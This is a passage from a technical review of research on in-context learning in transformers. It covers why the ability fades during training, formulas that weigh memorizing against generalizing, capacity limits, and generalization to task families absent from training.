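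The hybrid can also prevent in-context learning altogether. In-context learning appeared briefly when the researchers switched the hybrid-trained network to ordinary bursty data early, but never appeared when they switched late. This fits the finding that in-context learning needs many classes, because a network can learn the pairings for a few classes before the slower parts of the induction circuit have formed.

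The title's "coopetition" refers to this mixture of cooperation and competition, which the researchers reproduced in a small mathematical model. Four lists of numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, start at random values, and gradient descent adjusts them toward targets marked with a star. In simplified notation, with $\otimes$ for multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of another, the loss is

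$$\left(\|a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\mu\right)\|d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\alpha\|a\otimes d\|^2$$

Here $a$ stands for the first layer's role in in-context learning, $d$ for its role in the hybrid, and $b$ and $c$ for the parts that both use. The $\alpha$ term penalizes having both $a$ and $d$. Because $d$ has 160 entries and $a$ has 20, $d$ is slower to learn.

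The long-run outcome depends on the constant $\mu$. If it is 0.1, even a perfect $a$ leaves some loss that only $d$ can remove, so $a$ develops first and later shrinks to zero. If $\mu$ is zero, a perfect $a$ can remove the loss by itself, and in-context learning lasts. The model has few adjustable settings, and the researchers chose them to produce transience, so it was mainly useful for suggesting what to change in the training data.

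### Exact copies in the context

If the model is right, in-context learning should last once it reduces the loss as well as the hybrid does. It is at a disadvantage in the original data because the query and the matching context image are different drawings of the same character, so their match is imperfect and varies from sequence to sequence. The hybrid instead matches the query to a fixed label.

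Singh and colleagues removed this disadvantage by making the matching context image identical to the query. Each class still had 20 drawings, so memorizing was as hard as before. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network. It also showed no sign of declining in the larger 12-layer network, although without the change that network had not completely lost the ability in the same time. The result supports the earlier suspicion that imperfect matching caused the transience.

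Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) report a similar finding in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on the handwritten characters and found that including even one exact copy of the query in the context made in-context learning stronger and less transient. On three collections of more complex images, bursty sequences produced no in-context learning unless they contained exact copies.

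Their explanation concerns the start of training more than the end. As in Reddy's model, neither half of the induction circuit is useful without the other. Exact copies make the matching image trivial to recognize, so the head that links labels to images can form first. The two explanations are compatible, since copies could both help the circuit form and remove the reason to replace it.

Making memorization harder also helped. With only 200 classes, bursty training had produced no in-context learning, but strong in-context learning appeared when Bratulić and colleagues gave the query's class a wrong label in 20% of sequences. In bursty sequences the context showed the same wrong label, so the network could still answer by copying it. They then combined both changes on recordings of brain activity (EEG) and tested the network on three datasets it had not trained on, where guessing would score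 33%. Accuracy was 33% to 34% with burstiness alone, and 38%, 40% and 48% with both changes added.

Bratulić and colleagues suggest that exact copies help to explain why in-context learning seems stable in language models, since text often repeats the same tokens. This is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it. The fading that Singh and colleagues saw with LLaMA's token embeddings isn't evidence against it. Each class in their data consisted of five different tokens, so the query and its match in the context usually weren't identical.

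### Transience without induction heads

The switch in the first layer explains transience in one kind of network, but transience also occurs in others. Dragutinović and colleagues reproduced it in a single softmax attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, trained on their task of classifying points on a sphere. Each training run used a fixed number of ways to divide the sphere into classes. With 2, in-context learning barely appeared. With 4, 8 or 16, it appeared and then faded, and with 512 or 2,048 it was much more persistent. In the run with 16, the network's weights resembled the construction for a step of kernel gradient descent when in-context learning peaked, but no longer did by the end of training.

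*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also reports transience in a one-layer transformer trained to predict draws from an urn. This transformer never forms induction heads, so an explanation based only on them can't cover such cases.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found that in-context learning can also be transient in models that have no circuits to compete. They tested kernel regression and similar methods, which combine fixed features rather than learning new ones, on the regression task of Raventós and colleagues. As the amount of training data grew, these models first predicted from the average training task, then approximated ridge regression and did well on new tasks, and finally moved their predictions toward the memorized tasks.

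Turnbull and Simon's explanation is that the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorizing one. The general solution uses only the average of the training tasks and how much they vary in each direction. To memorize, a model must also learn finer irregularities in the set of training tasks, which happens later in training. On this view, a model that generalizes has not yet finished fitting its training tasks.

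They tested the idea on 12-layer transformers by changing the irregularities while keeping the number of tasks at 256. They mainly changed kurtosis, which reflects how often extreme values occur. With ordinary random tasks, the transformer generalized and then memorized. When they reduced the difference between the tasks' kurtosis and a bell curve's to 30% of its usual size, the transformer memorized later. When they removed the difference, it kept generalizing for the whole run. How long the ability lasted therefore depended on more than the number of tasks. Their theory still predicts that the transformer will eventually memorize, because the remaining irregularities are harder to learn but still learnable.

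### Losing the ability to handle new words

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, found that a model can lose the ability to learn from context with new tokens while keeping it with familiar ones. In a sentence such as "the gluck is wug", word order alone shows that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective. They gave such sentences, with random embeddings for the two words, to versions of the language model BERT saved at different stages of training. They then tested whether a probe could tell the noun from the adjective. The probe's accuracy spiked early in training and then fell to chance. They saw a similar loss in one larger language model, Pythia-1.4B.

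The researchers call this ability structural in-context learning, because it depends on the structure of the sequence and not on what the model knows about the tokens. In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar task, it always faded, while ordinary in-context learning mostly survived. The network eventually lost both only when the distribution of words was very skewed. The same pattern appeared in their modified version of the image task. A test that uses only familiar tokens would therefore miss the loss of structural in-context learning. L2 regularization didn't prevent this loss.

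Anand and colleagues had more success with *active forgetting*, which resets all token embeddings to random values every 1,000 training steps. Because the network keeps losing what it has stored about each word, it has to keep using the sentence. But it also never retains useful knowledge in its embeddings, so they tried stopping the resets partway through training, which they call *temporary forgetting*. With well-chosen settings, the network then memorized common words and was still almost perfectly accurate on words it had never seen.

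A related method worked on an already trained GPT-2 model. During 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, the researchers gave about 10% of the tokens random embeddings and restored the original ones after each step. The model became much better at simple logical arguments containing an unknown word, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same text didn't help. The researchers have not tried forgetting in large-scale pretraining.

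### How long a run has to be

Changing the architecture can also protect in-context learning. Chen and colleagues designed a network that processes the context and the query separately. Its in-context learning began to decline between 10,000 and 30,000 steps but then recovered. In one setting, the network ended with 91% accuracy on the in-context test and 89% on the in-weights test. This depended on adding random noise to its outputs during training, without which in-context accuracy ended at 55%, close to guessing.

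In the same experiments, L2 regularization and a version of temporary forgetting did worse than an unmodified transformer. These results may differ from the earlier successes because Chen and colleagues trained for only 100,000 steps, while Singh and colleagues had tested L2 regularization over tens of millions. A method that slows memorization may lower accuracy at first and improve it only later. The experiments were also too short to show that the new architecture keeps both abilities permanently.

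Most reports that in-context learning lasts can't rule out that it would fade in a longer run. Chan and colleagues' runs also looked stable at 500,000 steps. Linear attention on the regression task is a clear exception. Turnbull and Simon point out that in-context learning can't be transient there because the network can't represent the memorizing predictor.

In-context learning can also recover after it declines. When Singh and colleagues added feed-forward layers to their two-layer network and used five drawings per class, in-context learning faded and later returned. Zucchet and colleagues also found that networks trained on highly repetitive sequences for a long time did badly on sequences without repetition, but later began to improve on them.

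## Why does training settle on memorizing or on generalizing?

Training on a finite list of tasks rewards memorizing them, yet many networks come to resemble the generalizing predictor first, and some still resemble it when training ends. One explanation is that the generalizing predictor is simpler because it stores no tasks, which may make it easier to learn. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues turned this idea into a formula in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They used rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that explains behavior as the best response to an environment given the learner's limitations.

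### A formula for the balance

Wurgaft and colleagues describe training as a gradual comparison of two hypotheses, the memorizing predictor ("mem") and the generalizing predictor ("gen"). By Bayes' rule, the log-odds between them are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{mem}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{gen}\mid\text{data})}=\log\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{mem})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{gen})}+\log\frac{P(\text{mem})}{P(\text{gen})}$$

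The term after the equals sign measures how much better the memorizing predictor explains the training data. Loss is a negative log probability, so each training sequence adds, on average, the gap between the two predictors' losses, which is $\Delta L(D)=L_{\text{gen}}(D)-L_{\text{mem}}(D)$ for $D$ training tasks. After $N$ sequences, an ideal learner would therefore have evidence of $N\,\Delta L(D)$ in favor of the memorizing predictor.

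Neural networks use their data less efficiently. The gap between their loss and its final value typically shrinks as a power law, in proportion to $1/N^{\alpha}$. Summing this gap over $N$ training steps gives a total proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$, so the researchers replace $N$ with $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. If $\alpha=0.5$, four times as many steps provide only twice as much evidence.

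The last term is the network's initial preference. Here the researchers assume a bias toward simplicity, in which a predictor's prior probability is proportional to $2^{-K^{\beta}}$. $K$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that implements it, and $\beta$ adjusts how heavily the network penalizes long programs. Together, these assumptions give the log-odds

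$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

where $\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$ is shorthand for $\ln 2\,\left(K_{\text{mem}}(D)^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\right)$. The network's prediction is then a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs. The memorizing predictor gets the weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, and the generalizing predictor gets the rest.

### Deriving the threshold and transience

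Adding tasks favors generalizing in two ways. The memorizing predictor's program gets longer because it has to contain every task, while the generalizing predictor's program stays the same length. The loss gap also shrinks, because a long list of tasks resembles the distribution the tasks came from. More training favors memorizing, because the evidence for memorizing keeps growing while the complexity penalty doesn't.

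The two predictors have equal weight when $\eta=0$. Solving for $N$ gives the time to transience:

$$N^*(D)=\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\Delta L(D)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ the exponent is 2, so halving the loss gap makes $N^*$ four times as long, and so does doubling the complexity term. If a longer list of tasks did both, the wait would be 16 times as long. The following invented values show what this means for a run of 100,000 steps:

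| Training tasks | $\gamma\,\Delta L$ | $\Delta K^{\beta}$ | $N^*$ in steps | Behavior during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 1 | 10 | 100 | Memorizes almost from the start |
| More | 0.5 | 50 | 10,000 | Generalizes, then memorizes |
| Many | 0.1 | 100 | 1,000,000 | Still generalizes at the end |

The middle row shows transience. The task diversity threshold lies between the middle and bottom rows, at the number of tasks for which $N^*$ equals the length of the run, so on this account a longer run would have a higher threshold. The changeover is fairly quick. In the middle row, the memorizing predictor's weight rises from 5% at about 8,900 steps to 95% at about 11,200.

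### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on small transformers in three settings, with between 4 and 4,096 training tasks:

- In the urn setting, each task was an urn with its own mixture of ball types, and the network predicted the next ball from those already drawn.
- In linear regression, the setup followed that of Raventós and colleagues.
- In classification, each task was an item with one of two labels. The query was a noisy version of an item in the context, so the network could copy the label or recall it from its weights.

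The researchers estimated the complexities and losses separately, leaving only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to fit. For each network design and setting, they fitted these three numbers to the transformers' predictions at 80% of the combinations of training time and task number, and kept the rest for testing. The average scores, where 1 is a perfect match, were 0.97 for regression ($R^2$), 0.92 for classification (agreement) and 0.97 for urns (rank correlation). Fixing the exponents instead of fitting them worsened the match. Without $\alpha$, the formula predicted memorization much too early, and without $\beta$ it penalized complexity too heavily.

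Networks with wider feed-forward layers memorized more, and the fitted $\beta$ fell as width increased, so larger networks seem to penalize complexity less. But Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning faded more slowly in wider networks. The results may differ because Wurgaft and colleagues widened only the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located stored facts.

The formula also predicts that $N^*$ grows faster than the number of tasks, and it did in the urn setting. Raventós and colleagues found slower growth in their small transformer, where quadrupling the number of tasks only doubled the steps before it began moving away from ridge regression. The growth rate depends on which moment one measures, so the two results don't directly conflict. A network can start to move away from the generalizing predictor long before it is equally close to that predictor and the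 memorizing one.

### Measuring complexity inside the network

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) reached a similar trade-off from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same output. They measure complexity with the *local learning coefficient*, which works like an effective number of parameters. The coefficient is low if many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, and high if the solution depends on precise weight values.

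For a Bayesian learner with $n$ training examples, the log-odds in favor of memorizing are approximately

$$n\,\Delta\ell-\Delta\lambda\,\log n$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the memorizing solution's advantage in loss and $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference between its coefficient and that of the generalizing solution. Here too, a simpler but less accurate solution can win at first and lose later. The timing differs, however. With a loss gap of 0.01 and a complexity gap of 10, the changeover comes at about 9,100 examples. Halving the loss gap moves it to about 19,800, slightly more than twice as long, whereas the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues gives four times as long when $\alpha=0.5$.

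To test the explanation, Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on regression tasks with eight coefficients. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended up close to the memorizing predictor, those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 finished in between. With few tasks, the networks' predictions moved directly toward the memorizing predictor during training. As the number of tasks rose toward the threshold, the predictions veered further toward ridge regression along the way.

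The coefficients mostly behaved as expected. Among networks that memorized, the coefficient rose with the number of tasks and overtook the generalizing networks' coefficient at about the point where transience began. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks, even though memorizing more tasks completely would have required storing more. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks had only partly learned the memorizing predictor. They stress that gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so their theory supports the direction of the changes but not their exact timing.

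### Is the threshold permanent?

Raventós and colleagues reported that above the threshold, more training brings a transformer closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that this continues indefinitely. They compare a network's distances to the two predictors using a single number:

$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{d(h,\text{gen})-d(h,\text{mem})}{d(\text{gen},\text{mem})}\right)$$

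Here $h$ is the network and $d$ is the distance between two sets of predictions. The result is 0 if the network matches the generalizing predictor and 1 if it matches the memorizing one. In regression with 256 or 512 tasks, this number kept rising through 100,000 training steps, even though the network was also getting closer to ridge regression.

Suppose the two predictors are 1 unit apart, and a network is 0.4 from the generalizing predictor and 1.0 from the memorizing one. Its relative distance is 0.2. If further training reduces these distances to 0.3 and 0.8, the relative distance rises to 0.25, because the network has moved closer to both predictors but its distance to the memorizing one has fallen more.

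A slow rise like this is compatible with what Raventós and colleagues measured and doesn't mean the network has become worse at new tasks. But it weakens the case for a permanent threshold, because the same pattern appeared before transience in runs with fewer tasks. With 64 tasks, the distance to the generalizing predictor first shrank and then grew. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the same with more tasks if training continues long enough.

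Their own results give some reason to doubt the formula. It predicts that a network will eventually match the memorizing predictor completely, but with a constant learning rate (the size of the training steps), several networks leveled off partway there. Gradually lowering the learning rate made some runs follow the formula. In regression, however, this worked when the learning rate first rose to its full value over 500 steps but failed when the rise took 5,000. In the urn setting, with training runs of up to 10 million steps, the networks trained on the most tasks moved toward memorizing more slowly than predicted.

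A lasting threshold could exist if a network lacked the capacity to memorize a long enough list. Gibson and colleagues found evidence for such a limit in their transformers trained on Markov chains. The time for which the best general method lasted was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(K_2^*-K)^2}$$

where $K$ is now the number of training chains and $K_2^*$ is about 7,000. The formula gives a wait four times as long with 5,250 chains as with 3,500, and at 7,000 the wait becomes infinite. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, by contrast, the wait is finite for any number of tasks as long as the memorizing predictor has some advantage in loss.

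A separate measurement by Gibson and colleagues supports a limit of this size. The share of chains that a network memorized fell as the number of chains grew, and extrapolating the trend gives zero at about 5,000 chains. Both estimates are extrapolated from only a few random starting points, but Gibson and colleagues also identified a plausible cause of the limit. To memorize, their transformer compresses the context into a list of numbers that identifies the current chain, and a later feed-forward layer converts this list into a prediction. In a simplified version of the circuit, shortening the list sharply lowered the limit, and removing a hidden layer from the part that converts it cut the limit by a factor of ten.

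The urn setting is the same as the artificial documents of Cagnetta and Christensen, with urns as topics and balls as words. In their theory, with 512 topics, a vocabulary of 32 words and documents of 128 words, the general rule becomes useful after roughly 18 documents, and memorizing becomes possible at around 128 documents. Doubling the number of topics doubles the number of documents needed for memorizing but doesn't change the number needed for the general rule. The in-context phase therefore lasts longer with more topics, but it always ends.

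Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that transience is inevitable as the training data grow, unless something limits the model's weights or its training. This exception makes their result compatible with a capacity limit. Their theory gives the amount of data at which a sufficiently capable learner can memorize, while Gibson and colleagues estimate how many tasks a particular network can store. But the capacity explanation doesn't obviously fit every experiment. Raventós and colleagues found that widening their main transformer had no effect on its threshold, even though a wider network can normally store more.

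Carroll and colleagues had already raised the same problem. Their Bayesian theory implies that networks should always switch from generalizing to memorizing eventually, yet their networks above the threshold never began to memorize. Besides limited capacity, they suggest that the runs may have been too short, that networks may become harder to change late in training, or that gradient descent may differ from Bayesian inference in this case.

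To narrow down these possibilities, researchers could train one network design on longer and longer lists of tasks, with the same learning-rate schedule, and record how long it takes for the error on new tasks to start rising and for the training loss to drop below that of the generalizing predictor. If these times are all finite and grow smoothly with the number of tasks, the threshold depends on the length of the run. If they shoot up near a particular number of tasks, and that number rises when the network gets more capacity, a storage limit is more likely. A network that clearly memorized a list well above its supposed limit would refute that limit, but no finite run can prove that a network will never memorize.

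### The effect of learning speed

A network may also take longer to learn one solution than the other, a difference that loss and complexity don't measure. Gibson and colleagues tested the effect of learning speed on their lower threshold, about 94 chains, above which the transformer learns the best general method. When they slowed the formation of the circuit for that method by weakening its training signal, without changing the data or the architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. When they instead sped up memorization by giving a late layer the identity of the current chain, the threshold rose about tenfold.

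Slowing one circuit changes neither the loss gap between the ideal predictors nor the length of the programs that compute them. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues could match the result only if its fitted values changed, and it would not explain why they had changed. Chance also affects the outcome. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, varying only the random starting weights. Some learned the general method early, and others had not learned it after 50,000 steps.

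### Assumptions behind the fit

Before any training, the formula gives nearly all the weight to the generalizing predictor, which would mean that an untrained network generalizes almost perfectly. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply it only after the network's predictions have come close to some mixture of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, and they chose the cutoff by judgment. The formula also allows only two predictors, but some settings have more than two plausible solutions. Gibson and colleagues needed four predictors for Markov chains, because a network could memorize or generalize, and could do either using single items or pairs of neighboring items. Wurgaft and colleagues think extending their formula to such cases would be straightforward, but they haven't done so.

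Complexity is harder to measure because no procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. The researchers therefore wrote each predictor as a short Python program, added any stored tasks, and compressed the result with each of four standard compression programs. They used the size of the smallest file as their estimate. This measures how hard a predictor is to write in Python, which may differ from how hard it is for a transformer to learn.

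The estimate clearly failed in three classification setups. When there were few tasks, the two programs compressed to about the same size, but the transformers were strongly biased toward memorizing. The researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five in these setups. This restored a good fit, but they based the correction on the transformers' observed behavior.

Turnbull and Simon's experiments reveal another weakness. They trained transformers on 256 tasks, and the time at which the models memorized them varied greatly with how often extreme values occurred among the tasks. File size is unlikely to explain the delay, because lists of equal length should compress to files of similar size, and the researchers show that small differences in the memorizing predictor's accuracy don't explain it either. In a more extreme case, they trained a network with fixed features on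 only four regression tasks with three coefficients each, chosen to average zero and to vary equally in every direction. After a billion training examples, the network performed almost perfectly on new tasks and had not memorized the four, even though four tasks take up very little space in a file, which suggests early memorization. Wurgaft and colleagues designed their formula for transformers, so this case doesn't refute it, but it shows that the length of a task list can be a poor guide to how soon a model will memorize the list.

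Finally, the reported fits are for predictions on training tasks. When there are many training tasks, the two predictors give similar answers on them, so almost any mixture of the two will fit well, and a high score is weak evidence for the exact weights. Wurgaft and colleagues partly address this by comparing the predicted weights with the relative distances, which they had not used for fitting. The correlations were 0.98 or higher in all three settings, but the relative distances also come from training tasks. Predictions on new tasks would show how much in-context learning a network has kept, and the researchers list these as future work.

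## What happens when the context shows a kind of task absent from training?

A transformer trained on enough linear functions can learn new ones from context, but these are still the same kind of task. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested prompts from other kinds of function. They trained a transformer of the same design as Garg and colleagues' on about a billion prompts. The training data mixed several task families, such as linear functions, sine waves and small neural networks. Each prompt came from a single family, which the model had to infer from the examples.

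### Choosing among trained families

In one mixture, half the functions had 20 nonzero coefficients and the other half had two. After 16 examples, too few to determine 20 coefficients, the model predicted each kind about as well as a model trained on that kind alone. It could do this because a few examples were enough to tell the two kinds apart. Models trained on only one kind did badly on the other.

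Yadlowsky and colleagues then tried functions with about four nonzero coefficients, which never occurred in training. The model's predictions fell between those of the two specialized models, which raised the possibility that it could combine the families it knew. To test this more directly, the researchers used weighted sums of a line and a wave:

$$f(x)=(1-a)\,\beta_1x+a\,\beta_2\cos(2\pi\omega x)$$

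A model trained on lines and waves fitted either one well. When it was tested on sums of a line and a wave, its predictions were reasonable if one of them dominated, but erratic and inconsistent with the examples if both contributed substantially. The outputs contained no noise, so a few examples from such a sum rule out every line and every wave. An ideal Bayesian predictor for the training data would then have no hypothesis left, so the Bayesian theory doesn't determine what a network will do.

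The model also failed on waves with extreme frequencies, though its predictions stayed good at moderately unusual ones. The average frequency in training was 1, and frequencies below 0.01 or above 5 were so rare that the billion prompts contained at most about 100 of them. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on a general ability to learn. They leave open whether this holds for language models. They tried to train a version that took numbers as tokens, but its loss barely fell.

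### Treating a new task as a familiar one

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, found a pattern in such failures. They trained three GPT-2-style models, one on linear functions of 20 numbers, one on weighted sums of the squares of 20 numbers, and one on small neural networks, then gave each model prompts from all three families. For comparison, they used gradient descent to fit a linear function, a weighted sum of squares or a neural network to the same examples.

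Given enough examples, each transformer's error was close to that of the ordinary model from the family it was trained on. The transformer trained on linear functions, for example, treated sums of squares as if they were linear data. Squaring gives the same result for positive and negative inputs, so the best linear function for these data is zero everywhere. A longer prompt only brings a learner restricted to linear functions closer to that useless answer.

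On an unfamiliar family, the transformers trained on linear functions and on sums of squares also showed *double descent*, with error peaking at 20 examples and then falling again. Ordinary linear regression does the same. With exactly as many examples as coefficients, one linear function passes through every example even if the data are not linear, but it may need huge coefficients. Suppose there is one coefficient and one example, with an input of 0.1 and an output 1 above the best-fitting line. Matching that example exactly changes the slope by 10. With many more examples, no linear function fits all of them exactly, and the deviations partly cancel.

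Wang and colleagues found that training on more linear functions did not help with the other families, even when they used a million linear functions, far above the threshold that Raventós and colleagues had found. The two results are compatible because Raventós and colleagues tested only new linear functions, though Wang and colleagues say that their result refutes the earlier finding.

Wang and colleagues also tested a model trained on all three families together, using square roots, cubes, sums of a linear and a quadratic function, and neural networks of a slightly different type. On all four, it did about as well as the best of the three specialized models, which was always the one trained on neural networks. This makes sense because neural networks can approximate many other functions. But training on both linear and quadratic functions gave the model no clear benefit on their sums.

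Building on earlier theory, Wang and colleagues also analyzed how an ideal predictor chooses among the tasks it knows. If tasks $a$ and $b$ make up shares $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ of the training data, their relative weight after reading a prompt is

$$\frac{\tilde\pi_a}{\tilde\pi_b}=\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}\;e^{\Psi_x+\Psi_w}$$

With a long prompt, $\Psi_x$ favors the task whose training inputs look more like the inputs in the prompt. Wang and colleagues proved that $\Psi_w$ favors the task with smaller errors on the examples, even if neither task is correct. The proof assumes that the example inputs vary by the same amount in every direction, which is rarely true of real prompts.

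### Arbitrary labels and arbitrary rules

Language models can often classify text even when meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" replace "positive" and "negative". Wang and colleagues suspected that models do this by finding a similar example in the prompt and copying its label, rather than by learning a new task.

In one experiment, small transformers were trained on a pure copying task, using a list of vectors that stood for words. The label of each item was the vector $s$ places further down the list, with the same $s$ throughout a prompt. Models trained on $s$ between 50 and 150 had trouble with labels from other parts of the list, and models trained on wider ranges did better. Copying an arbitrary label is therefore a skill that models can learn from varied training.

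In a second task, the model also had to work out which examples were similar. Each input $x$ now consisted of random numbers, and its label came from this position in the list:

$$\lfloor 0.4\,w^{\top}x\rfloor+s$$

The brackets mean rounding down, so inputs for which the linear function $w^\top x$ gives similar values share a label. Wang and colleagues trained three models on values of $s$ from 100 up to 200, 1,000 or 2,000. On values between 3,000 and 3,100, only the model trained on the widest range succeeded. When they replaced the linear function with a quadratic one, all three models failed, although the correct label usually appeared in the prompt. To copy the right label, a model must identify which inputs should share a label, and these models had learned to do this only for linear rules. On this account, a language model can label film reviews "foo" and "bar" because it has already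 learned to recognize sentiment.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights that represents each word by 4,096 numbers. They sorted 1,000 words into ten classes by applying a random linear rule to the first 30 of these numbers, and gave each class an arbitrary word as its label. Llama's accuracy stayed near 10%, the level of guessing. It did far better when the prompt repeated the same ten words and labels 20 times, so that it could copy the answers. Llama-2-7B showed the same contrast.

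The classification task is learnable in principle. A small GPT-2 model trained on a version of the task solved it, though with a simpler vocabulary in which each word was represented by 20 numbers. But to a human reader, the words would seem to be assigned to classes at random, because the individual numbers in a word's representation have no obvious meaning. Predicting text also gives a model little reason to sort words by those numbers. The experiment is good evidence that these two models could not learn an arbitrary rule over their internal representations, but the task is so odd that the result is weak evidence about new rules in general.

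In contrast, *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports strong in-context learning of new functions of several variables. Wang and colleagues have responded to earlier results of this kind by arguing that pretraining text may include statistical data produced by similar functions. This could be true but is hard to test, because their claim concerns unfamiliar families of functions, and one can always treat a success on a particular function as a new case of a familiar family.

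### Leaving out part of a family

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used only linear functions but left some of them out of the training distribution. Each task was a set of ten coefficients, which they treated as an arrow of length 1. All possible tasks form the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions, and the angle between two arrows measures how much their tasks differ. Tasks 180° apart have the same coefficients with opposite signs.

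The training tasks came from a cap of the sphere, like the part of a globe within a certain distance of the North Pole. A cap with a half-angle of 90° is the northern hemisphere, one of 120° extends to latitude 30° south, and one of 180° is the whole globe. Goddard and colleagues trained 12 models on caps with half-angles from 15° to 180° and tested them with 50 examples per prompt.

When the cap's half-angle was below about 120°, the models did well only on tasks inside the cap. Above that angle, they did about equally well on all tasks, even those almost opposite the cap's center. When the researchers added noise with variance 0.25 to the outputs, this transition came at about 135°.

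The ideal Bayesian predictor for the cap can't do this. It considers only tasks inside the cap, so on a task outside it the best it can do is choose the nearest one inside. If the angle between that choice and the true task is $\gamma$, the average squared error is

$$\|w-\hat w\|^2=2-2\cos\gamma$$

With a 120° cap, the task opposite the center is 60° away from the nearest training task. A predictor that uses that nearest task has an error of 1, the same as always answering zero. The transformers beat the nearest-task predictor outside the cap because, like those of Raventós and colleagues, they had not fully fitted their training data. Here, however, the new tasks had zero probability even under the distribution that the training tasks came from.

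Above the transition, the models performed much like least squares, which works equally well in every direction. Models trained on caps of up to about 90° beat least squares on tasks inside the cap when the prompt was short, because they needed fewer examples to choose among a narrower set of tasks. Specializing in this narrower set also made them perform poorly on tasks outside the cap.

A 120° cap covers about 94% of the area of a ten-dimensional sphere, so the models above the transition had missed only a small part of it. But coverage alone can't explain the result, because the transition also came near 120° in three dimensions, where the same cap covers only 75%. The angle was also about the same in models with two, three or ten layers, but it changed with the type of task. It was about 135° for a yes-or-no classification task, and about 60° or 135° for small neural networks, depending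 on how the researchers sampled the networks' weights.

To separate the spread of the tasks from their number, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more models, four for each combination of 12 half-angles and ten task counts between 4 and 2,048. The results fell into three phases:

- Models with too few training tasks fitted those tasks but failed on new ones, both inside and outside the cap.
- Models with enough tasks from a narrow cap solved new tasks inside it but not outside.
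- Models with enough tasks from a wide cap solved new tasks anywhere on the sphere.

Training on a few tasks spread over a wide cap was not enough for the model to handle even new tasks inside the cap, probably because the training tasks lay too far apart. A large number of tasks and a wide spread therefore can't substitute for each other. The task counts can't be converted into the threshold of Raventós and colleagues, because Goddard and colleagues drew the phase boundaries at a fixed level of error.

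### When the gaps are fillable

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, propose that for this kind of success, a new task should lie in the *span* of the training tasks, meaning that it is a sum of training tasks, each multiplied by a number. They trained a GPT-2-style model on three cosine waves, $\cos(\pi x)$, $\cos(2\pi x)$ and $\cos(3\pi x)$, with varying heights and only one wave per prompt. The model learned mixtures of the three with very small error, although it had never seen a mixture. A model trained on only one of the waves did worse the more a mixture differed from that wave.

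They proved a similar result for linear functions and a single layer of linear attention. In long prompts without noise, the layer's prediction for a query $x$ approaches $x^\top Pw$, where $P$ keeps only the part of the task $w$ in the span of the training tasks. If $w$ makes an angle $\theta$ with that span, the share of $w$'s squared length that is lost is $\sin^2\theta$, which is 25% at 30° and 100% at 90°. This fits a 2025 study by Hill and colleagues, cited by Goddard and colleagues, in which transformers failed on linear tasks at right angles to the training tasks.

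The model in the cosine experiment probably succeeded, while Yadlowsky and colleagues' model failed on a line plus a wave, because the cosines had fixed frequencies. Only three coefficients were unknown, so the problem was a form of linear regression. In the line-plus-wave experiment, the frequency changed from prompt to prompt, and the model had to estimate it while also separating the wave from the line.

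A transformer can fail on a new task even when that task lies in the span of its training tasks. Even a cap with a half-angle of 15° spans all ten dimensions, but the model trained on tasks from that cap failed on tasks outside it. The training tasks must also vary enough in each direction for the network to learn a method that works there.

For linear problems, theory predicts better performance on unfamiliar tasks than some experiments have found. *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* (2024) describes an error bound that holds even for tasks far outside the training distribution. But *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) found that a 12-layer transformer trained on least squares became inaccurate when the distribution of target outputs changed, whereas gradient descent did not. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and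 Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives an error bound that grows with the distance between the training and test distributions of tasks. This is an upper limit on the error, so a model could still succeed on distant tasks.

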